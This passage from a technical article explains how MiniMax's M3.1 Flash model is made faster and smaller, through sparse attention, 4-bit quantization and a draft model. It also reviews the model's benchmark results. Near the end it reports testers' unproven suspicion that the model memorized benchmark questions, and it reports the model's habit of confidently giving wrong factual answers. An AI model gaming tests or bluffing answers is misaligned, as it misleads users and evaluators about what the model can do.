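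For M2, MiniMax tried another shortcut, sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to the most recent stretch of text. It tested many mixtures of windowed and full attention, training them on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, says the windowed versions did significantly worse on tests longer than 32,000 tokens, though there was little difference on shorter ones. In one example VentureBeat cited from the report, the score on a word-extraction task in RULER at 128,000 tokens fell from 90.0 to 72.0.

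Sun's explanation was that some attention heads learn early in training to search the whole context for matching text. MiniMax had started from a model with full attention and added the windows later, and further training couldn't reorganize those heads. One could keep full attention for only the heads that need it, but Sun thought finding them all was nearly impossible.

MSA avoids this problem because any head can still reach any part of the context, though not all of it at once. In a 10-billion-parameter pilot model, Lai and colleagues compared MSA with a sliding window that covered the same number of tokens. The windowed version was worse at predicting the text of agent tasks throughout training. MSA also keeps ordinary keys and values, which makes prefix caching much easier to support. vLLM supported prefix caching for M3 from the first day.

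Sun's warning about benchmarks still applies, however. The MSA paper again uses MMLU and BBH, two tests that failed to reveal the weakness of the M1 design, and its model is about a quarter the size of M3. Lai and colleagues do add long-context tests, including RULER, which had revealed the problem with sliding windows. MSA lost 1.35 points on RULER's word tasks, compared with 18 for the sliding window on M2. The models and the exact tasks differ, but a gap that wide is a good reason to think MSA is the better shortcut. Sun, who had defended full attention for M2, also co-wrote the paper on MSA, which replaced it.

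### How MSA differs from other methods

Other Chinese developers have tackled the same problem mainly by storing less for each token, reading fewer tokens, or both.

| Method | What it stores for each token | What it reads | How it finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | Full keys and values, plus an index key | Blocks of 128 tokens | Highest-scoring token in each block |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) | A compressed form of the keys and values | Individual tokens | A separate score for each token |
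| MoBA, from Moonshot AI | Full keys and values | Very large blocks | Average of the keys in each block |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA), from DeepSeek | A compressed form of the keys and values | Everything | No selection |

MLA complements sparse attention. It shrinks every entry in the cache, which saves memory and reading time, but the model still reads every entry. DeepSeek built DSA on top of MLA to get the benefits of both. MSA leaves the entries at full size, so it needs a bigger cache, but it can run on the grouped-query attention that most open models already have.

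MSA selects tokens more coarsely than DSA. To include one useful token, it has to include the whole block of 128, and each group of heads can attend to only 16 blocks at a time. DSA can select the same number of tokens individually, wherever they are in the context. However, MSA makes a separate selection for each group of heads, while DSA uses one selection for all its query heads. Blocks are also faster to fetch than scattered tokens because their contents are contiguous in memory.

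MoBA also uses blocks, but it scores each one by the average of its keys. Suppose one block has a single token with a score of 8 and 127 with a score of 0, while every token in another block scores 1. The averages are 0.06 and 1, so MoBA would select the second block. MSA uses the maximum score and would select the first, which is probably the right choice when the relevant material is one particular definition or name. An average could work better when the relevant material is spread through a passage.

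In the M3 launch post, MiniMax claimed that MSA divides the cache "more precisely" than DSA and MoBA and so covers more of the useful context. This is plausible for MoBA, which uses large blocks, but less plausible for DSA, which selects single tokens. Lai and colleagues don't compare the quality of the three methods on the same model, and without such a test nobody can say which gives the best answers for a given amount of computing.

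### What changed in M3.1 Flash

M3 used MSA in 57 of its 60 layers and kept full attention in the first three. When the weights came out, 凤凰网 reported that M3.1 Flash made those three layers sparse as well. Unsloth also lists the model as having sparse attention across all layers. This is probably at least part of what MiniMax meant by "more aggressive sparsity" in its launch post.

Making the last three of M3's 60 layers sparse saves a large share of the work at long contexts, but makes almost no difference for a short question. At a million tokens and one byte per number, M3 reads about 10.5 GB of keys, values and index keys for each new token, of which the three full layers account for 3.1 GB. With every layer sparse, the total falls to 7.8 GB, about a quarter less. The saving in prefill is larger. If M3 has the same 64 query heads as the test model, its three full layers account for about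 60% of the attention arithmetic at that length, and making them sparse cuts the total by more than half.

Removing the full layers might hurt tasks like counting words or comparing many documents, because only those layers let M3 combine information from the entire context in a single step. The MSA paper is somewhat reassuring. Lai and colleagues describe their test model as using MSA in every attention layer, and it still came close to full attention at 128,000 tokens. But M3.1 Flash is nearly four times the size of that model, and its context window is eight times as long.

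No published test appears to measure M3.1 Flash's accuracy near a million tokens. None of the benchmarks MiniMax names in its launch post is a long-context test. Some of their tasks produce long records, so a model that handled long contexts badly would probably do poorly on them, but a good score doesn't show how far back the model can reliably find a fact. Tan and colleagues caution that a longer window doesn't by itself make a model use distant evidence reliably, since more text also contains more passages that the model could mistake for the right one. Anyone planning to give M3.1 Flash a million tokens of code or contracts should first hide some known facts at different points in the text and check whether the model finds them.

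## Why is it faster and smaller than M3 with the same number of parameters?

M3.1 Flash is smaller than M3 because it stores most of its parameters in about half as many bits. That also makes it faster, since a chip generating one token at a time spends much of its time reading numbers from memory. To increase speed further, MiniMax added a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead and changed how its service distributes electrical power among its chips.

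### What 16, 8 and 4 bits can hold

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so 16 bits can form 65,536 patterns, 8 bits can form 256, and 4 bits only 16. A number format gives each pattern a value. With fewer patterns the values lie further apart, and the computer has to round more.

| Format | Patterns | Values from 1 upward | How it stores 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 65,536 | 1, 1.0078, 1.0156, … | 1.2969 |
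| FP8, E4M3 type (8 bits) | 256 | 1, 1.125, 1.25, … | 1.25 |
| FP4, E2M1 type (4 bits) | 16 | 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1.5 |

Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Developers commonly train in BF16 and quantize afterwards. The 4-bit format in the table can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Most of a model's weights are much smaller than 0.5, so rounding them directly to these values would turn nearly all of them into zero.

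NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, solves this with a shared scale. It takes 16 numbers at a time, divides them all by one scaling factor so that the largest lands near 6, and rounds the results to the list. Suppose the largest of 16 weights is 0.75. The scale is then 0.75 / 6 = 0.125, and five of the weights come out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.125 | Rounded to the list | Multiplied back |
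|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.31 | 2.48 | 2 | 0.25 |
| −0.20 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.1875 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The scale takes 8 bits, so a group of 16 numbers needs 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number. As *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains, each full table of numbers also gets one 32-bit scale, but this adds almost nothing per number because millions of numbers share it.

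Groups are small because one unusually large number makes rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If the first weight were 6 instead of 0.75, the scale would be 1, so the 0.31 would become 0.5 and the three smaller weights would all become 0. In a group of 16, this affects only the other 15 numbers. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) measured the benefit on stored keys and values. Giving every 16 numbers their own scale brought a Llama model's predictions 11 times closer to those of its 16-bit version, and those of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, 103 times closer.

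### Training with the rounding switched on

The simplest way to get a 4-bit model is to round the weights after training, but then training can't adjust the model to the rounding errors. Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds the weights during training. It keeps a precise copy of each weight but runs the model with the rounded ones, so the training signal reflects any harm from rounding.

The model rounds the weight of 0.31 to 0.25. If 0.25 is too low to give good answers, training raises the background copy a little at a time. Once the copy passes 0.3125, halfway between the two nearest storable values, the rounded weight jumps to 0.375. Training can also adjust other weights to make up for errors that remain. Rounding has no useful slope for training to follow, so developers usually ignore the rounding step when the signal passes back through the model.

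*QATFactory* (2026) gives an idea of the benefit. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning and averaged the model's scores on five tests. The 16-bit version scored 52.1%. Rounding it to NVFP4 after training lowered the score to 48.1%, while a version trained in NVFP4 scored 50.8%. Training with the rounding therefore recovered about two-thirds of the loss. It also made the whole training run 1.23 times faster, which would appeal to a company as short of computing power as MiniMax.

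杨 (2026), in *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B*, listed quantization-aware training (QAT) among the efficiency measures MiniMax announced with the weights. vLLM mentions it for the KV cache, and Unsloth for both attention and the routed experts (those the router chooses among). *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that ordinary QAT becomes complicated and unstable for models that go through several stages of training after the first, as most agent models do. It recommends instead training the 4-bit model to reproduce the output probabilities of its full-precision version.

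### Which numbers went to 4 bits

When MiniMax published the weights, it said it had moved the routed experts to "W4A4" (4-bit weights and activations). It also said it had moved attention from "Q8KV8" (8-bit queries, keys and values) to "Q8KV4" (8-bit queries, 4-bit keys and values).

| Part | Precision in M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|
| Routed experts | 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations |
| Shared expert | 8-bit |
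| Queries, in the indexer and the main attention | 8-bit |
| Keys and values, including the index keys | 4-bit |

Activations are the numbers a layer computes for the token it is working on. Putting them in 4 bits lets a chip multiply them directly by 4-bit weights. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the peak speed of 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's GB300 chip is three times that of 8-bit. This helps most in prefill, where arithmetic is more often what limits speed. 4-bit activations don't make the download smaller, because the model creates them as it runs.

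Attention can't use that shortcut here because its queries have 8 bits and its keys have 4. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) points out that a mismatch like this adds a conversion step. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, vLLM uses a new instruction to do the conversion inside the attention program, so the chip still fetches only the 4-bit numbers from memory.

Queries are an exception because the model uses each one once and discards it, so shrinking them would save no cache. The shared expert is also an exception because it processes every token, so its errors would affect everything the model writes, and it is too small a part of the model for shrinking it to save much space.

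### How much space this saves

At 8 bits per number, the keys and values of one token take up 60 × 1,024 = 61,440 bytes across the 60 layers. At 4.5 bits, they take up 61,440 × 4.5 / 8 = 34,560 bytes, which is 43.75% less. vLLM's figures for the two models, given here, exclude the index keys, which shrink in the same proportion, from 128 bytes per layer to 72. With the index keys included, a million tokens of context take up about 39 GB at 4.5 bits.

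Because the model stores less, it also reads less. At a million tokens, it reads 4.4 GB for each new token, instead of the 7.8 GB it would read if every layer were sparse.

The checkpoint, the file that holds the weights, is 250.1 GB, which is 44.6% smaller than the 451.5 GB checkpoint of M3's 8-bit release. At 16 bits each, 428 billion parameters would take 856 GB.

The drop in size is so large, even though only the routed experts moved to 4 bits, because those experts hold most of the parameters. Everything outside them processes every token, so it has to fit within the 23 billion active parameters. That leaves at least 405 billion in the routed experts, which take 228 GB at 4.5 bits each. Unsloth says the rest of the model is in MXFP8, an 8-bit format with one scale for every 32 numbers, which comes to 8.25 bits per number. At that size, 23 billion parameters take 24 GB, for a rough total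 of 252 GB, very close to the actual file size.

Because its weights and cache are both smaller, M3.1 Flash can serve many more people on one machine. According to vLLM, four Nvidia B300 processors can hold 76 conversations of 256,000 tokens each at once with M3.1 Flash, compared with 28 with M3. Each conversation takes 16.1 GB of cache in M3 and 9.1 GB in M3.1 Flash, so the space that held 28 now holds about 50. The 201 GB saved on weights has room for another 22, which brings the total to about 72, close to vLLM's figure.

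This gain in capacity doesn't by itself make any one answer arrive sooner. A service can use the extra capacity to serve more customers and lower its price, or it can run fewer conversations on each machine and answer each one faster.

### What rounding may cost in accuracy

The best way to measure how much quality M3.1 Flash loses in 4 bits would be to run it on the same benchmarks in both 4 and 16 bits. MiniMax's launch post doesn't include this comparison. Unsloth publishes figures for how often its converted copies choose the same next token as the weights it converted, but MiniMax had already put those weights into 4 bits, so the figures don't measure the loss from MiniMax's own conversion.

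Results from other models are mixed, especially for the cache. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) reports that plain NVFP4 caches cause severe accuracy drops on long contexts, but that a more careful method stays within half a point of a 16-bit cache on average. The paper on Hopper chips found that vLLM's default 4-bit cache raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.27 to 1,542. That model seems unusually fragile, since an 8-bit cache also damaged it badly. Unlike M3.1 Flash, the models in these tests were not trained for a 4-bit cache.

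A closer comparison is *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two agent models that also use a mixture of experts and had extra training to cope with 4-bit numbers. On 35 benchmarks, the median score with a 4-bit cache was 99.36% of the 16-bit model's, only slightly lower than the 99.52% with an 8-bit cache. Nvidia still released the model with the 8-bit cache as the default, citing running efficiency and software readiness. Those models replace many of their attention layers with another design, so they depend less on the cache than M3.1 Flash does.

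In M3.1 Flash, a small rounding error in an index key can push a block from 16th place to 17th, and then that group of attention heads doesn't read the block at all. Ordinary models don't have this weakness, because a small error in a normal key only slightly changes how much weight a token gets. Training with the rounding on should make such misses rarer. Any that remain will probably occur at very long contexts, where each group reads only 16 of thousands of blocks.

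For someone deciding whether to use the model, the missing comparison matters less than it might seem, because a benchmark run on the released weights already reflects any accuracy lost to rounding. But the precision can differ between hosts. On 23 October, *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the tracking site ModelIndex, listed one provider as running the model in 4 bits and another in 8, and gave no precision for MiniMax itself.

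### Guessing several tokens at once

Quantization makes each pass through the model faster, and speculative decoding reduces the number of passes. Normally the model needs a full pass for each token it generates, and much of that time goes to fetching weights. Once the chip has fetched them, it can use them on several tokens for little extra time. The model can't generate several tokens at once, because each depends on the one before, but it can check several at once if something else proposes them.

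The proposals come from a draft model, which is small and quick. M3.1 Flash comes with one of a type called DSpark. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, introduced the design at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. Suppose the large model has just written "The". One round then goes like this:

1. The main part of the draft model guesses the next five tokens in a single pass. It gives scores to the possible words for all five places at once.
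2. Because it scores the places separately, the guesses may not fit together. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "of course" and "no problem", which can get mixed into "of problem". A much smaller component, the Markov head, therefore goes through the places in order and adjusts each one to suit the word just before it. The draft is now "file was not found today".
3. Another small component estimates how likely each guess is to survive if the ones before it do. A scheduler uses these estimates to decide how many guesses are worth checking, and it keeps fewer when the machine is busy. Here it drops "today".
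4. The large model checks the remaining four guesses in one pass, from left to right. It accepts "file" and "was", rejects "not", and writes "deleted" instead. It throws away "found", which followed a rejected word.

The large model has produced three tokens, "file was deleted", in one pass instead of three. If it had accepted all four guesses, it would have added a fifth token of its own. vLLM's suggested settings for M3.1 Flash have the draft model guess seven tokens at a time on Nvidia chips and three on AMD chips.

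### Why the guesses don't change the answer

A weak draft model doesn't lower the quality of the text, provided the software follows the right rule for accepting guesses. Suppose the large model gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gives it probability *q*. The software accepts a guessed token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger than *q*. If it rejects the token, it picks a replacement from the tokens for which *p* is larger than *q*, with probability proportional to *p* − *q*.

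Suppose there are two possible next words. The draft model gives "not" 60% and "deleted" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. When the draft model proposes "deleted", the software always accepts it. When it proposes "not", the software accepts it half the time (30 / 60) and otherwise outputs "deleted". So "not" appears 60% × ½ = 30% of the time and "deleted" appears 40% + 30% = 70% of the time, which matches the large model's probabilities.

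*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves this for any two sets of probabilities. A token *x* can appear either as an accepted guess or as a replacement, and the two chances add up to *p*:

$$\underbrace{\min(p(x),q(x))}_{\text{accepted guess}}+\underbrace{p(x)-\min(p(x),q(x))}_{\text{replacement}}=p(x)$$

A bad draft model therefore wastes time but doesn't make the text worse. The scheduler in step 3 must not use later guesses to determine whether to check an earlier one, because that would favor some words over others and the proof would no longer hold. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in DeepSeek's service by using estimates made two rounds earlier to set the number of guesses to check.

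### How much time the guesses save

The gain depends on how many tokens each round produces. If *a*₁ is the chance that the large model accepts the first guess, *a*₂ the chance that it accepts the second after accepting the first, and so on, then the average number of tokens for *n* guesses, as set out in *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026), is

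$$\tau = 1 + a_1 + a_1a_2 + \dots + a_1a_2\cdots a_n$$

The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies itself. With seven guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each, the average is about 4.2 tokens out of a maximum of eight. The seventh guess adds only 0.2 because it counts only if the six before it are accepted.

The time per token is the sum of the drafting and checking times, divided by this average. NVIDIA (2026) measured the average for a DSpark draft model it trained for M3. The table combines those measurements with invented but reasonable times: 20 milliseconds for an ordinary pass, 2 for drafting and 24 for checking.

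| Task | Tokens per round | Time per token | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5.26 | 4.9 ms | 4.0 times |
| Average over 11 kinds of task | 3.97 | 6.5 ms | 3.1 times |
| Long contexts (32,000 tokens) | 3.27 | 8.0 ms | 2.5 times |
| Roleplay | 2.22 | 11.7 ms | 1.7 times |

Code and mathematics gain most because their next tokens are easier to guess. A model built for coding agents therefore benefits more than MiniMax's character chatbots would.

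Real gains may be lower. Checking adds more time in a mixture of experts than in simpler models, because eight tokens can use many more experts than one, and the chip has to fetch all of them. On a busy machine, checking guesses that fail also takes time away from other customers. For that reason, DeepSeek had used only one guess per round in its service. When it switched to DSpark, its V4-Flash model wrote 60–85% faster for each user at the same total output. In August, vLLM (2026) tested several kinds of draft model on AMD chips, with M3 as one of the large models, and found that the gains varied with the method, the number of guesses and the task.

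Nvidia released a draft model for M3 in July, so people who run their own copies can use drafting with either model. MiniMax now supplies its own draft model. How much this improved the company's hosted service depends on whether the service already used one for M3.

### Power-aware scheduling

The third efficiency measure concerns electricity. MiniMax said in its announcement of the open weights that it uses "power-aware scheduling" to distribute power finely among its computing cards and keep them running at high speed.

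That description is short, but power limits are a familiar problem. An AI chip slows down when it reaches its power limit, and a data center has a limit for all its chips together. Prefill draws more power than decode because its arithmetic is heavier. MiniMax may be giving more of the power budget to the chips that can use it. We can't tell from the announcement how much speed this adds, but any gain is limited to MiniMax's data centers, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get it.

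### Is it really three times as fast?

MiniMax says in its launch post that M3.1 Flash makes "online inference nearly three times faster", with a median output speed above 170 tokens per second. If the claim refers to output speed, M3 must have run at about 60 tokens per second. An answer of 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning, would then take about a minute instead of almost three. The post doesn't give M3's speed or the test conditions, so readers can't check the comparison from it.

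In everyday use, the "more aggressive sparsity" that the post credits can't be the main reason for the speed. In a single conversation with 10,000 tokens of context, M3 reads about 24 GB of weights and about 0.2 GB of cache for each new token, so removing the cache reads would save only 1%. Smaller weights help more. Going from 8.25 to 4.5 bits per weight would cut the reading by a factor of 1.8, but some parts stay at 8 bits, so the actual reduction is smaller.

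That is still less than a threefold speedup, and the draft model is the most likely source of the rest. If MiniMax served M3 without one, drafting alone could have doubled the speed, and a threefold gain would be unsurprising. If M3 already had one, the improvement must come more from better software, newer chips or lighter loads on each machine.

Outside measurements support MiniMax's speed claims only indirectly. In vLLM's tests on Nvidia's GB300, M3.1 Flash reached 418.9 tokens per second per user, so MiniMax's figure of 170 is well within what the model can do on good hardware. But vLLM's figure was the best result from a setup tuned for quick answers, while MiniMax's is a median for a public service. ModelIndex measures the speed of such services directly, with prompts of about 10,000 tokens, but its page still had no result for MiniMax on 23 October. A fair test of the threefold claim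 would send the same prompts to M3 and M3.1 Flash on MiniMax's own service at the same times of day, since services slow down when busy.

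## How well does the model perform?

M3.1 Flash is much better than M3 at work that involves tools. In MiniMax's own tests, it roughly matched or beat two strong American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at office work and programming. Outside tests confirm a large improvement over M3 but place it further behind the leading models than MiniMax's tests do. They also show that it almost never declines to answer a factual question, even when it can't answer correctly.

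### MiniMax's own scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way. In its launch post, MiniMax highlights the five benchmarks below and CyberGym, a cybersecurity test on which the model scored 82%.

| Benchmark | Type of work | M3.1 Flash | American models in MiniMax's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation-Bench v1.0.6 | Business workflows | 62.2 | Opus 5: 50.3; GPT-5.6 Sol: 45.8 |
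| BankerToolBench | Banking | 76.2 | Opus 5: 76.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Programming | 73.7 | Opus 5: 74.0; GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.0 |
| OSWorld V2 | Operating a computer | 61.7 | First place claimed among Chinese models only |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 29.6 | First place claimed among Chinese models only |

All these figures come from MiniMax. The American models' scores on Automation-Bench are in Developpez.com's *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax* (2026), their DeepSWE scores are in 雷峰网's *大肥鱼遇劲敌* (2026), and the tie on BankerToolBench is in 智东西's *正面硬刚DeepSeek！MiniMax M3.1 Flash发布，输出卷到200+TPS，价格砍到1/2* (2026).

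**Automation-Bench** comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business programs. Its 600 tasks reproduce real workflows in sales, marketing, operations, customer service, finance and human resources. In an invented example, a customer writes that she has paid the same invoice twice. The agent has to find her in the sales database, where another customer has the same name, and look up both payments in the accounting program. It then reads the refund rules in a shared document, refunds one payment, closes the support ticket and tells the account manager. Afterwards a program can check that the records show exactly one refund, of the right amount, to the right customer, regardless of what the agent wrote to her.

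M3.1 Flash scores 62.2 on AutomationBench v1.0.6, 11.9 points ahead of Opus 5. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, chance moves a score on 600 tasks by about four points either way, so luck is unlikely to explain the lead. Differences in how MiniMax ran the models could still explain some of it. In its launch post, MiniMax also places the model "among the top performers" on AutomationBench-AA, a different version of the benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs.

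In **DeepSWE**, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, the model gets a software project and has to understand the code, add a feature or fix a fault, and test its own work. The usual score is the share of tasks it solves on the first attempt. Datacurve gave most models in an earlier set of results a margin of error of about four points, so the scores of 73.7, 74.0 and 73.0 are effectively tied. Riley noted that nobody had independently checked M3.1 Flash's result.

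**BankerToolBench** tests multi-step planning, financial compliance and consistency across files, such as making sure a spreadsheet and a presentation give the same figures.

**OSWorld V2** tests whether a model can operate a computer and carry out a task across several applications. A group led by the University of Hong Kong published the original OSWorld in 2024. In that version, the model works from screenshots, using a mouse and keyboard, and a script checks the resulting files and settings.

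**Agents' Last Exam** covers long professional tasks with economic value. 智东西 describes the score as a pass rate, which means M3.1 Flash fails about seven tasks in ten. MiniMax claims first place among Chinese models on this test and on OSWorld V2, but not first place overall, so at least one American model probably did better on each.

The model's gains look smaller when it can't use tools. 智东西 lists a score of 43.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In June, Artificial Analysis measured M3 at 37% on the same exam. A gain of about six points is modest for a model that MiniMax presents as a generational leap, though the two testers may have used different settings.

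### Which rivals, and under what conditions?

The makers of both American models in the table had released newer ones by the time M3.1 Flash came out on 19 October. 爱范儿's *和 Opus 5.5 同题交卷，MiniMax M3.1 让 Flash 开始超纲了* (2026) had already compared M3.1 with Claude Opus 5.5 on 2 October. 智东西 describes a user comparing the Space Bunny preview with a model called GPT-6 Sol, so GPT-6 was out too. MiniMax's claim to have reached "the level of leading models" is therefore based on a comparison with previous versions.

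Test conditions also affect the scores. A model usually scores higher with more reasoning effort, but it uses more tokens. An agent's score also depends on the program around the model, which determines what tools it has and what happens when a command fails. MiniMax published notes on its test setup for M3, but the text of the M3.1 Flash launch post has none, so anyone trying to reproduce the scores would have to guess the settings.

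M3's record is a reason for caution. When it launched M3 in June, MiniMax said the model surpassed GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, and approached Claude Opus 4.7. An outside tester then ran M3 on DeepSWE and published the results as *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*. The tester used mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands, with one attempt per task and no cost limit.

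| Model | Reasoning effort | Tasks solved on DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Extra high | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Max | 54% |
| MiniMax M3 | Default | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not listed | 10% |

The scores for the other models come from Datacurve. The two strongest had higher effort settings than M3, which may explain some of the gap, but hardly 40 or 50 points. M3 did badly on this benchmark, though it did well on the one MiniMax chose for its launch.

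M3.1 Flash scored 73.7 on DeepSWE, more than five times M3's score. The newer result is for v1.1 of the benchmark, which could be easier, but American models' scores show little sign of that. GPT-5.5 got 70% in the earlier results, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 73% on v1.1. So most of M3.1 Flash's improvement on this kind of task is probably real. It's less clear how far the improvement extends to other programming work, because MiniMax could have trained the model heavily on tasks like DeepSWE's.

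### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. M3.1 Flash scored 42 on launch day, according to *Preiskeller 🚪 Wer zahlt noch für KI?* (Schock, 2026), and 43 by 20 October. M3 had 29 at the time. *中國AI市場價格戰升級 稀宇科技新模型M3.1 Flash API降價七成* (何, 2026) noted that M3.1 Flash's score put it ahead of most Chinese "Flash" models and slightly behind DeepSeek's.

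By November, M3.1 Flash's score had dropped to 29 because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index. M3 scored 19 on that version, after 55, 44 and 29 on earlier ones, so an index score means little without its date. The ratio between the two models has been steadier. M3.1 Flash scored 1.48 times as much as M3 in October and 1.53 times as much in November.

Artificial Analysis built the November version, 5.0.1, from nine tests. Five of them involve working as an agent:

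- AA-Briefcase: office and research work
- AutomationBench-AA: workflows across business software
- Terminal-Bench 4.0: programming and other work through typed commands
- FrontierCode-AA 2.0: changes to open-source software projects
- Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1: scientific research through typed commands

The other four are GDP.pdf, on reasoning about professional documents; HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam; CritPt, on physics; and AA-Omniscience, on factual knowledge. With this mix, a model built for agents can score well overall even if its factual reliability is weak.

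M4 scored 47 on version 5.0.2, which lists the same nine tests with a small update to Terminal-Bench. The fair comparison is therefore with M3.1 Flash's 29, not its 43 from October. M4 is about 18 points ahead, a larger gain than the 10 points between M3 and M3.1 Flash.

Artificial Analysis also reports a median score of 43 on version 5.0.2 for models that cost more than a dollar per million tokens. M3.1 Flash scores 29, far below that median, even though the group includes many models that aren't considered leading. It nearly ties Opus 5 on the benchmarks MiniMax chose, but not on this broader set of tests.

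### Faster, but not sooner

M3.1 Flash takes about as long as M3 to finish a task from the index (17.1 minutes against 17.6), although MiniMax advertises it as nearly three times faster. Artificial Analysis calculates this time by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by the speed at which it writes them, so if M3.1 Flash is faster, it must also be writing more tokens per task.

How many more tokens M3.1 Flash writes than M3 depends on M3's speed. If MiniMax's claim holds on these tasks, M3.1 Flash writes nearly three times as many tokens per task. But Artificial Analysis has measured M3 at 108 tokens per second, and MiniMax's median of 170 for the new model is only 1.6 times that, which would make the increase about 50%. M3 wrote 105 million tokens to complete the whole index, so M3.1 Flash probably needed roughly 160 million or more. M4 needed 143 million, twice the median for models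 in its price range.

Some of the higher score may therefore come from longer reasoning, which uses up the time that faster output saves. Users should still notice the speed on smaller jobs. In Artificial Analysis's separate measurements of single requests and agent sessions, the wait for the first word of the answer fell from 92 seconds with M3 to 50 with M3.1 Flash.

### How often it guesses

Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions in six subject areas. An AI program writes the questions from academic and industry sources. To discourage guessing, the scoring deducts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for a partly right answer or a refusal. Artificial Analysis also instructs the model to answer only when it is confident.

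The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

M3.1 Flash's rate is 92.8%, up from 18.4% for M3. The model gets 56.2% of the questions right, and the rate applies only to the remaining 43.8%, so it doesn't mean that 93% of all the model's answers are false. *MiniMax的低价攻势，撞上“背题”疑云* (熵野, 2026) converts the rates for both MiniMax models into numbers of questions. The table adds Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has a similar index score, using the differences that 熵野 reported.

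| Out of 100 questions | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 17 | 56 | 55 |
| Wrong | 15 | 41 | 25 |
| Partly right or declined | 68 | 3 | 20 |
| Hallucination rate | 18.4% | 92.8% | 55.2% |
| Right minus wrong | 1 | 16 | 30 |

M3.1 Flash answers nearly every question, including some it should decline, while M3 declined most of the time. When it answers, M3.1 Flash is right about 58% of the time, compared with about 52% for M3.

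Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The bottom row of the table approximates this score. M3.1 Flash scores higher than M3 because its extra right answers outnumber its extra wrong ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash answers almost exactly as many questions correctly as M3.1 Flash but scores nearly twice as high, because it declines more of the questions it would get wrong.

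Whether the change from M3 is an improvement depends on how much a mistake matters. M3.1 Flash would easily beat M3 in a quiz. Someone who wants the dose of a drug or the text of a regulation may prefer M3, because with M3 they would usually end up looking it up.

### Did it memorize test questions?

The steep rise from 16.7% to 56.2% correct made some users suspicious. The two models have the same number of parameters, and how many facts a model can recall usually depends a good deal on its size.

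M3's refusals explain part of the rise, because it surely could have answered some of the questions it declined. But they can't easily explain all of it. To reach 56 right answers, M3 would have needed to get 39 of the 68 declined questions right, or about 57%. That is a higher rate than it achieved on the questions it did answer, which were presumably easier for it. M3.1 Flash must have learned many new facts, though how it learned them is disputed.

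熵野 described an experiment in which a tester known as Binkg altered a sample question published by Artificial Analysis. The original question was which long-range method of capacity planning in manufacturing forecasts the number, location and size of new plants. The answer is resource requirements planning (RRP). Binkg changed "long-range" to "medium-range" and replaced the new plants with the labor, equipment and capacity needed to carry out the master production schedule, which makes the right answer rough-cut capacity planning (RCCP). Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model both switched to RCCP, but M3.1 Flash still answered RRP.

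熵野 repeated the test in English and got the same wrong answer from M3.1 Flash, but the model answered correctly when 熵野 asked in Chinese in a new conversation. So the model can distinguish the two methods, and the English wording seems to trigger the old answer, which looks like memorization of this one question. But a public question can get into training data through any web page that quotes it, and one example is almost no evidence about the thousands of others.

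A second tester, 猫老板, keeps a private set of logic, mathematics and programming questions and replaces some of them every month. M3.1 Flash reportedly scored close to full marks on the old questions and close to zero on the new ones. It averaged more than 40,000 tokens per question but solved some hard ones with about 10,000, which suggests it may have learned their solutions in training. This would be better evidence than Binkg's, because the questions aren't public. But the new questions may simply be harder, so one would need to see how other models did on both sets.

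Binkg theorizes that MiniMax saw the questions when Artificial Analysis tested M3 through the company's own service, and then trained on them. Any company that hosts its own model could do this, but 熵野 pointed out that nobody has produced request logs or training records showing that MiniMax did. The best way to test this unproven accusation would be to use new questions that no MiniMax service has received.

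### When it can look things up

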